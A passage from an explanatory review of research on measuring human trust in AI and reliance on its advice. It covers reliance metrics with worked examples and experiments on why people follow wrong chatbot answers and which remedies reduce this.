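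Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether the questionnaire works for AI and whether it measures one thing or two. They replaced "system" with "AI" in its wording and showed 1,485 US adults two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. In each pair, one system worked well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that the sky is brown.

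Scharowski and colleagues then checked how well each assumed structure reproduced the pattern of answers. The RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, should be below 0.06. It was 0.157 for a single scale and 0.103 for separate trust and distrust scales. Separate scales therefore fit much better, and although their RMSEA was still too high, they met the researchers' thresholds on two other measures. The researchers recommend reporting trust and distrust separately.

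Trust and distrust scores correlated at -0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less. Trust was linked to positive emotions (0.41) much more strongly than distrust was (-0.17), which also suggests that the two are distinct. But people often respond differently to negatively worded statements whatever the topic, so the wording may explain part of the apparent distinction.

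These videos were an easy test. Almost anyone can tell a chatbot that says the sky is brown from one that doesn't, but an evaluator may need to know whether users can distinguish a system that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 97%. Lee and See's definition of trust also requires that people have something to lose, and the participants did not.

Many studies use weaker measures than this one. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the questionnaires they borrow, and researchers rarely check whether the altered version still works. Other studies ask a single question or write their own scale, so their results are hard to compare.

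Researchers also mean different things by trust. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 journal articles and distinguished *cognitive* trust, a judgement that the system is competent and reliable, from *affective* trust, a feeling of security or attachment. Making a chatbot warmer might raise affective trust but not cognitive trust, so two studies that measure different kinds could disagree about whether trust increased.

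Measuring only trust can also hide opposing judgements that cancel out. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, people rated advice in the style of an online community better than AI-style advice on its message and safety, but thought its source was less knowledgeable. Their trust in the two did not differ significantly.

### Trust in the adviser, the AI or the pair

People often receive AI advice through a professional, so a patient who says "I trust it" could mean the professional, the software or the two together. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) asked about each separately. Its 157 participants played students choosing courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, then found the mistake in a rule book, found it by asking an AI assistant to check,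 or learned of it from an assistant that monitored the conversation automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

Participants rated three statements about the adviser, the AI assistant and the pair, such as "I can trust the information presented by the advisor". Errors by the adviser lowered trust in the adviser on all three statements. On a separate scale from 1 to 100, advisers working without AI scored 64 when they made an error and 85 when they didn't. Trust in the AI assistant did not change significantly, even though it had caught the mistake. Trust in the pair fell significantly on two of the three statements, but by less than trust in the adviser.

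The assistant never made a mistake, so the study can't show whether people would blame it for one. Only 109 participants saw a version with AI, which is too few to rule out a modest gain in trust.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then ran a medical version, in which 166 people imagined being the patient in a video of an ultrasound scan for blood clots. When they combined the two studies, errors again lowered trust in the human and had no significant effect on trust in the AI or the pair. They did not test whether errors lowered trust in the human significantly more than they lowered trust in the AI, so that difference is less certain than these results suggest.

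People's ratings of one party can depend on the other, even when they are asked about each separately. In the medical study, people rated technicians' expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when an AI automatically monitored the technicians' work, and at 4.6 when there was no AI. The technicians performed equally well in both versions.

### Advice-taking, delegation and the trust game

The most common behavioural measures record how people respond to advice. The *agreement fraction* is the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share in which they change their first answer after seeing the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

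weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone expects a repair to cost $100, the AI says $200, and they settle on $150, the weight they gave the AI's advice is 0.5. People can also respond to advice without changing their answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' confidence before and after they talked to an AI assistant, so the researchers could detect someone who kept the same answer but had begun to doubt it.

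*Delegation* measures the share of tasks that a person hands over, as when operators in Lewandowsky's simulated pasteurisation plant gave up control of a pump. The person decides before seeing any output, so delegation is a better model of using an agent to book a flight than of asking a chatbot about a headache.

The *trust game* comes from economics. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to a chatbot. The researchers tripled what the participant sent, and the chatbot decided how much to return:

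payoff = (100 − points sent) + points returned

The measure of trust is the number of points a participant sends to the chatbot. If a participant sends 60 points, the chatbot receives 180. The participant finishes with 130 points if the chatbot returns half, and with 40 if it returns nothing.

The game involves a real risk, which most questionnaires lack. But it measures whether people expect the chatbot to be fair, and someone can doubt its fairness while trusting its factual answers. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, which is a good reason to send nothing. How much people send also depends on how much they like to gamble.

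### Do attitude and behaviour move together?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured both trusting behavior and self-reported trust in the same people. They recruited 2,400 participants, 400 each from the US, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, who chatted about everyday topics with GPT-4o (the August 2024 version). The researchers made the chatbot more or less humanlike by varying its design, such as its name, tone and response speed, and its sociability, meaning its warmth, empathy and interest in the user. Afterwards, participants played the trust game and answered three questions, including "How much do you trust the AI system?"

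Participants rated the most humanlike version about 0.4 points more human than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale, but they sent the two versions almost exactly the same number of points (*d* = 0.002, where 0.2 counts as a small difference). Their answers to the trust questions were not significantly higher for the most humanlike version either.

Neither measure changed, so their apparent agreement is weak evidence that they would change together. The researchers also compared group averages, which doesn't show whether the individuals who reported more trust sent more points.

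Humanlike design raised the trust that people reported in Brazil, while humanlike design without the extra sociability lowered it in Japan. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues do not report matching changes in the points people sent. This hints that the two measures can disagree, but each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers call the comparisons exploratory.

Studies that compare individuals find a loose connection between trust and reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested AI support for fact-checking and found a correlation of 0.43 between trust and agreement with the AI, so trust accounted for 18% of the variation in agreement. Yet within each of the three versions of the system, the correlation was negative (-0.35, -0.17 and -0.35), though the middle result could be due to chance.

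A reversal like this can happen if some versions raise both trust and agreement, but within each version the less trusting users agree with the AI more. Checking may partly explain why they agree more. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A sceptic who checks a mostly correct AI will often agree with it. The pattern is surprising enough to need replication, but it shows the risk of pooling people who used different versions.

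*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI and found that only trust in its competence predicted whether people relied on it. The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, *p* = 0.04) and could be due to chance, because the study tested several dimensions.

Some people rely on systems they don't trust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticised AI for hallucinations and weak mathematics but still used it heavily. One said it was the only option at 2 a.m.

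Jones and colleagues found that people generally followed an assistant more often when they rated it higher. But participants still followed one assistant in 61% of final trials after rating it 2.5 out of 7. In two of the four experiments, the final question was one on which the participant had been especially unsure, so people may have followed a poorly rated assistant because they had little trust in their own answer.

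Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for recording what people decide, though they may help predict later decisions. For example, a student who follows an AI only because no tutor is available may stop once one is. *Trustworthy FinAInce* sensibly recommends recording whether people accept, reject or verify the advice, as well as what they say they intend to do.

### Formulas for appropriate reliance

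Counting how often people follow advice doesn't show whether they were right to follow it. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two formulas for this in 2023, which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out in detail. The person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Researchers then look only at cases in which exactly one of the two, the person's first answer or the advice, was right:

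relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a test of 100 questions produces 60 such cases:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 |
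| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 |

Relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. Ideally both would be 1. Researchers need both figures because a person who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who always ignores it scores the reverse.

These people switched in 42 of the 60 cases, or 70%. If they had switched at random 70% of the time, they would have scored about 0.70 and 0.30, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to switch.

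Relative self-reliance is often calculated from few cases, because it only counts those where a person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. If people keep their right answer in 8 of 20 such cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. These cases become rarer as AI improves. If people get 60% of questions right alone and an AI gets 97% right, and their errors are unrelated, fewer than 2 questions in 100 qualify, so researchers would need over 1,000 answers to collect 20 cases. They can plant wrong advice instead, but participants then experience a much worse system than the real one and may treat it differently.

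The formulas leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can tell whether the person in these cases relied on the AI or simply held the same view. Excluding them is reasonable, but it misses the harm that agreement can cause by making people overconfident. For example, a patient who suspects a migraine may decide not to call a doctor after a chatbot suggests the same thing.

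An older approach counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had already given that answer. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice on 30 questions. On 20 of them, the person's first answer is right, but they abandon it in 12 cases. On the other 10, the person is also wrong at first and doesn't change their answer. The older approach counts 22 of the 30 cases as overreliance, or 73%. Schemmer's approach leaves out the 10 shared mistakes and counts only the 12 of 20 cases in which the person abandoned a right answer, or 60%.

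Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios to measure how strongly a technology dominates its users. Their ratio for automation bias divides the odds of abandoning a right answer by the odds of keeping it, both calculated over all the questions. In the 100-question test, it is (12/88) / (8/92) = 1.6. A value above 1 means that people given wrong advice abandoned a right answer more often than they kept it.

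### What do the mistakes cost?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's scores with the best they could have achieved. It distinguishes following the AI too often or too rarely overall from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. The AI is right on 70, the person's first answer is right on the other 30, and the available information is always enough to tell which answer is right. The person follows the AI in 90 cases and is right in 65 of them. In the other 10, the person keeps their own answer and is right in 5, for a total of 70 correct answers.

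| Decision-maker | Times they follow the AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 70 |
| Real people | 90 | 70 |
| Ideal, but must follow the AI 90 times | 90 | 80 |
| Ideal | 70 | 100 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI exactly when it is right and scores 100. If they had to follow it 90 times, they would follow it in all 70 cases where it is right and in 20 where it is wrong, and would score 80. People score 70, so they lose 20 points by relying on the AI too often and another 10 by not distinguishing well enough between cases where it is right and cases where it is wrong.

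Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that anyone could gain from combining the two sources. This is the ideal score minus the score from always using the better source, here 100 − 70 = 30:

reliance loss = (100 − 80) / 30 = 0.67

discrimination loss = (80 − 70) / 30 = 0.33

The losses add up to 1, which means that people did no better than if they had always followed the AI.

Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI more often than is ideal, in this example in 90 cases instead of 70. Most other researchers use the term to mean following the AI when it is wrong, and the two definitions can conflict. If people followed the AI in exactly 70 cases but were right to do so in only 50, they would not over-rely by Guo's definition. But they would score only 60, and they would lose all 40 points by misjudging which cases to follow the AI in.

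The two problems call for different solutions. Telling people how often the AI is right might correct how often they rely on it, but people who follow it in the wrong cases need help recognising where it fails. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that used law-school entrance questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases.

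The results depend on how well the available information could show whether the AI or the person is right, which researchers have to estimate. Suppose it only sorts the 100 disagreements into 60 where the AI is right 55 times and 40 where it is right 15 times. Following the AI in the first group gives 55 points and following the person in the second gives 25, so the ideal score falls from 100 to 80. People who score 70 then miss 10 points instead of 30.

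This is a serious problem for text questions because nearly every case is unique. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the observed data as if they contained all the relevant information, which overstates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve. They then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious estimate, which supported the same conclusions.

### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies published since 2018 that used people's decisions to measure appropriate reliance. They found little agreement on how to do it:

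| Measure | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance (rejecting right advice) | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |

Accuracy is the most common measure, but it can improve even when people's judgement doesn't. If a hospital replaces its AI with a better one, nurses who approve everything it suggests will make more correct decisions. Raees and Papangelis also argue that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately, since a person may trust a system just because it agrees with them.

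The studies often used unrealistic participants and systems. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and 7 studies used a simulated AI. A simulated AI lets researchers control exactly when the advice is wrong, which the formulas require, but its errors may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real AI. Few of the studies measured how reliance develops over time.

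Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching from their review. Research on AI advice as a whole therefore probably uses the formulas for appropriate reliance much less often than the 22 studies they included.

### Does asking for a first answer change behaviour?

Twenty of the 22 studies asked people to answer before they saw the advice, which may change the behaviour the researchers want to measure. People who have committed to an answer may defend it. They have also had to think about the question, which someone who asks a chatbot straight away may never do. Either effect would make people follow advice less in experiments than in ordinary use.

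Casolin and colleagues give the main argument for having people answer before they see the AI's output. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

Fogliato and colleagues tested the objection directly in an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction along with the question. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. This is reassuring but not decisive, because accuracy can stay the same while reliance changes. If a person and an AI are right about equally often, following the AI more will hardly affect the number of correct answers.

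People's first answers may also depend on the AI. von Felten and colleagues had 46 people use an AI tool to decide whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the tool had learned from data with too many dengue cases. The researchers noticed that repeated use could shift people's answers before they saw the advice for a new patient. Someone who had learned from the tool to suspect dengue would then agree with it from the start. The case would drop out of both formulas, so the measure would miss some of the AI's strongest influence.

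Researchers can avoid this by collecting all the first answers before anyone sees any advice, as Jones and colleagues did with their 30 questions. People may still defend their first answers, so researchers should also test a group that sees the advice before answering.

Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly without help, and the AI's advice is wrong. If 48% of those who answer before seeing the advice give the correct final answer, compared with 40% of those who see the advice immediately, then asking for a first answer keeps about 8 in every 100 people from being misled. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about -6 to 22 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would run from about 4 to 12 points.

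The objection is strongest for chatbots, because people often consult them when they don't have an answer. If they are forced to guess first, the study records an answer they never held, and switching to the AI's answer then counts as a change of mind. For these uses, comparing people with and without the chatbot is a better way to measure its influence, though it can't show which individuals the chatbot misled.

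## Why do people follow AI advice that is wrong, and what reduces it?

People probably follow wrong AI advice mainly because they expect it to be right and can't easily tell when it isn't. In work published in 2026, several research teams studied this by knowingly giving people false answers. Some also tested whether money, feedback or a fact-checking button made people more careful.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

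In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that tend to prompt a particular wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven such puzzles in a laboratory. Of these, 121 were randomly assigned to work alone, and the other 238 could open a chatbot (GPT-4o) beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

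Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer by themselves. The change in accuracy is a better measure. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If access made no difference on puzzles where people didn't open the chatbot, they got about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 puzzles on which they did (14.3 / 0.528). By the same calculation, they got about 46 more when the chatbot's answers were right.

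People with the chatbot therefore did better overall, getting about 51% right, even though it was wrong roughly half the time. At these rates, having the chatbot would raise people's accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call what they observed *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, or deliberately handing part of a task to a tool such as a calculator. But they count every wrong AI answer that people followed as surrender. This would include people who worked through the puzzle and made the usual mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how hard people thought.

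Participants seem not to have noticed the chatbot's errors. Those who had the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who did not, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a second experiment with 485 people, those with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, and those with no limit followed it 74.6% of the time. Across all the experiments, people were more likely to follow wrong advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

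### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests how the availability of AI affects whether people admit that they don't know an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered the questions wrong almost every time.

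In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined: without AI | Declined: with AI | Correct: without AI | Correct: with AI |
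|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third study (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth study (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The third study reminded people of the payment before every question. The fourth showed the AI's answer automatically, as many search engines do, instead of waiting for people to ask. Only the second study measured confidence. Unpaid participants' confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

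Payment made people more accurate when they had AI, but they still did much worse than people without AI. In the third study, paid participants without AI would have lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, while those with AI would have lost about 36 cents of a possible 60. The researchers had predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when AI was available, but they found no significant difference.

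Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that people thought the AI was probably right. With these payments, answering makes sense whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants didn't know which model they were using, and it was reasonable to expect a good answer. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest but often got the others right.

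The two explanations call for different remedies. If people answer because they overestimate the AI, telling them how often it is right on such questions should make them say "I don't know" more often again. If fluency itself lowers how sure people need to be before they answer, that information should help less. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking participants, before each answer, how likely they think the AI is to be right.

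### A friendly manner

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes false health information more believable. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared set and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news report).

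Participants found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar think this is because its style weakened the usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. The study measured how credible people found the assistant after one exchange, not whether they would act on its advice, and people who rated the ginger answer higher would not necessarily refuse chemotherapy because of it.

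In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which gave three right answers and three wrong ones. A warm version of the chatbot used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" People agreed with its wrong answers significantly more often than with those of a neutral version. Warmth roughly doubled the estimated odds of agreeing with both wrong and right answers, though the result for right answers narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Warmth may therefore make people agree more in general, which helps them when the chatbot is right.

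Self-doubt may also lead people to follow wrong AI advice. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments on how people respond to AI suggestions when events surprise them. When events went as expected, people tended to dismiss AI suggestions that contradicted their view. After an unexpected event, they tended to assume that the AI was right and that they had failed to understand it. They deferred even more when its output was clearly absurd.

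### How much harm does this do in ordinary use?

The researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong, so these experiments can't show how often wrong advice harms people in everyday life. They had good reason to control this, because an accurate chatbot makes so few mistakes on its own that a study relying on them would need a great many answers. Yazan and colleagues first planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had answered incorrectly, but newer models got most of them right, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves. Controlling which answers are wrong also separates the effect of wrong advice from the effect of hard questions.

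To estimate harm, researchers have to combine how often people follow wrong advice with how often they receive it:

share of answers that are wrong and followed = error rate × share of wrong answers followed

If people follow 80% of wrong answers, a chatbot that is wrong half the time misleads them on 40 questions in 100, and one that is wrong 3% of the time misleads them on 2.4. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) made a similar calculation for confidently worded answers. It multiplied how often these were wrong by how often people relied on confident wording, and estimated the risk of overreliance at nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. These estimates will be too high if people recognise some of the wrong answers despite the confident wording.

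Sceptics can reply that people stop checking for errors when they are rare. Suppose a nurse checks a system that is wrong 10% of the time and catches 80% of its errors, so 2 wrong answers in 100 get through. The hospital then buys a system that is wrong 3% of the time, and the nurse stops checking. Now 3 wrong answers in 100 get through, so the more accurate system does more harm.

This can happen only where people were catching most of the errors. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected only about 20% of the wrong answers they saw. At that rate, 8 wrong answers in 100 would get through with the first system. With the second, no more than 3 would get through even if nobody checked. The reply is therefore more worrying for trained staff who check carefully than for people who rarely check. What people use the system for also matters, because they may bring more serious questions to a chatbot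 that has always been reliable for them.

Marcoccia and colleagues note that older research on automation supports the idea that people check less as their trust grows, but that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same extent when AI is usually right. Researchers could give one group a chatbot that is wrong on 15 of 30 questions and another group one that is wrong on 1 of 30, then show everyone the same wrong answer to question 31. If each group had 200 people, and 80% of the first and 90% of the second followed the wrong answer, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 17 percentage points.

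Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in conversations from 2023 to 2025 that people had shared publicly or agreed to release. Of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. Users who did neither weren't necessarily careless, since some may have looked the answer up elsewhere and many may have had good reason to accept it. The records don't show which answers were wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a harm rate.

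### When is an answer worth checking?

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from it. In a simple version of this idea, checking is worthwhile when

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a mistake would cost someone $50 and a check catches 80% of errors. The check is worth $20 on average if the chatbot is wrong half the time, but only $1.20 if it is wrong 3% of the time, which may not be worth five minutes' work. Someone who stops checking an accurate chatbot may therefore be acting sensibly. But a patient with a dangerous headache could lose far more than $50, so even a slow check is worthwhile for them.

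People rarely know these figures and may misjudge them badly. Remedies can show people when an answer is likely to be wrong, make checking easier, increase the penalty for mistakes, or require people to think whether or not they consider it worthwhile.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong AI advice, though researchers once hoped they would help people spot an AI's mistakes. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. That experiment came before ChatGPT, but a 2025 test with language models had a similar result. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of 18 studies, report that explanations in that test made people rate answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on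 wrong answers. Providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, while a source gives the user something to check. Explanations can help when checking them is easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, where following a marked route is far faster than finding one. A paragraph about why a film's turtle is green doesn't make the answer easier to check, because it comes from the same system as the answer and the reader has no way to test it.

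Sources help only if they support the claim and people open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links raised trust in the answers, and invalid or invented links raised it as much as real ones. This suggests that many people treat the presence of a link as evidence in itself. The study didn't measure whether people acted on the answers, and its topics were mostly political.

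Chatbots have often given users few sources to check. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin examined, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Reading sources also takes time, so a user who checks every link loses much of the time that the chatbot saved.

### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

A system can show users how confident it is so that they check the doubtful answers and accept the rest. Li and Aral tested this by highlighting low-confidence passages in orange and, for some answers, high-confidence passages in green. Both versions lowered trust, though the one with green lowered it less. Participants also spent less time on highlighted answers and clicked less, so the colours did not prompt them to look more closely.

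Making people more distrustful of a system in general stops them following some wrong answers, but if the system is usually right, they will reject many more right ones. Suppose highlighting makes people reject one in ten of the answers they would otherwise have accepted, regardless of colour. If the system is right 95% of the time, they would reject about 19 right answers for every wrong one. Those who can find the right answer another way lose only time, but some will end up with a worse answer.

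General warnings seem to have little effect. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students who saw ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no warning. Users have probably learned to ignore the notice because it appears under every answer.

Specific warnings look more promising. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, also covered in the review, describing where an AI tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three tasks. Such descriptions teach people part of the error boundary, so they can keep accepting good advice elsewhere. But somebody has to find the pattern of failures first, and rewrite the description when the model changes.

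### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with decisions about nutrition. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which is a problem for any company whose users can switch to a competitor.

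Later results give reason to doubt that making people ask for advice helps much. In the film experiments, participants who had to request the AI's answer did so on most questions. They got 11% of the questions right without payment and 16% with it, compared with 7% and 14% when the answer appeared automatically. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. Shaw and Nave's participants also had to open the chatbot themselves, and they still followed most of its wrong answers.

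Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice is a stronger measure, because they can't skip it by clicking a button. However, it made no clear difference to accuracy in Fogliato and colleagues' re-arrest experiment. It also helps only if the person knows something about the question, since otherwise they may defend a bad guess against good advice.

The time it takes to prevent each mistake depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that having people give their own answer before seeing the AI's takes 20 seconds per question and reduces the share of wrong AI answers they follow from 80% to 60%. Over 1,000 questions, this adds about five and a half hours. With a chatbot that is wrong half the time, it prevents 100 mistakes, at about three minutes each. With one that is wrong 3% of the time, it prevents 6, at almost an hour each. Spending an hour to prevent one mistake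 could be worthwhile for prescriptions but not for recipes.

### Making checks easier

Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the health assistant's false answer. One group had no way to check it, one saw a small warning icon, one could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and one had to click the button to continue. McVerry reports that nearly half of the people with a choice used the button. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button.

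People who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so the check may not have caused their lower trust. Comparing everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button avoids this problem, because assignment to those groups was random. The study used only false answers, so it can't show whether checking would reassure people about true ones. A real checking tool would sometimes be wrong, and if it approved a false claim, users might believe the claim more firmly than if they had never checked.

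Many people don't check a chatbot's answers even when checking is easy. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button next to the chatbot and tracked which pages people visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. They were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

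Searching didn't clearly help. Visiting ordinary websites wasn't significantly linked to accuracy, while visiting other AI tools was linked to slightly higher accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so web searches would probably help more with most questions. The result for other AI tools is only a correlation, and two AI systems that learned from similar text may make the same mistake.

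Some participants made the opposite error and rejected correct answers because they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot. An easy check could help persuade them to accept good advice.

### Paying for accuracy and giving feedback

The most encouraging evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. About half earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. The others received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

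| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after opening the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People who received payment and feedback became better at telling right advice from wrong. They followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, whereas a general loss of trust would have made them reject more of both. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

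The last three rows are less encouraging. Payment and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles without the chatbot. Relative to that higher baseline, people gave 29% fewer right answers when the chatbot was wrong, almost the same as the 28% drop in the other group. The figures without a chatbot are imprecise because they come from only one puzzle per person, but they suggest that payment and feedback mostly improved people's own reasoning and did little to reduce the proportion of right answers they lost by following wrong advice.

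The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment on its own and found that it reduced how often people asked for the AI's answer. In the third film experiment, for instance, unpaid participants asked on 5.3 of the six questions and paid participants on 4.5. Asking less often helped because the AI was almost always wrong. With a good system, it would be underuse, and an employer who penalises staff for mistakes made with AI might just discourage them from using it.

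Feedback is hard to provide outside an experiment because somebody has to know the right answer. A hospital could provide it by mixing old cases with known outcomes into a nurse's work, but these would take up some of the nurse's time.

Whether paying people for accuracy helps also depends on the type of question. A motivated person can solve a puzzle by thinking harder, but they can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen. Someone asking a chatbot about a headache already has good reason to want the right answer, so a nurse they could phone at night would help them more than a reward for accuracy.

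## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

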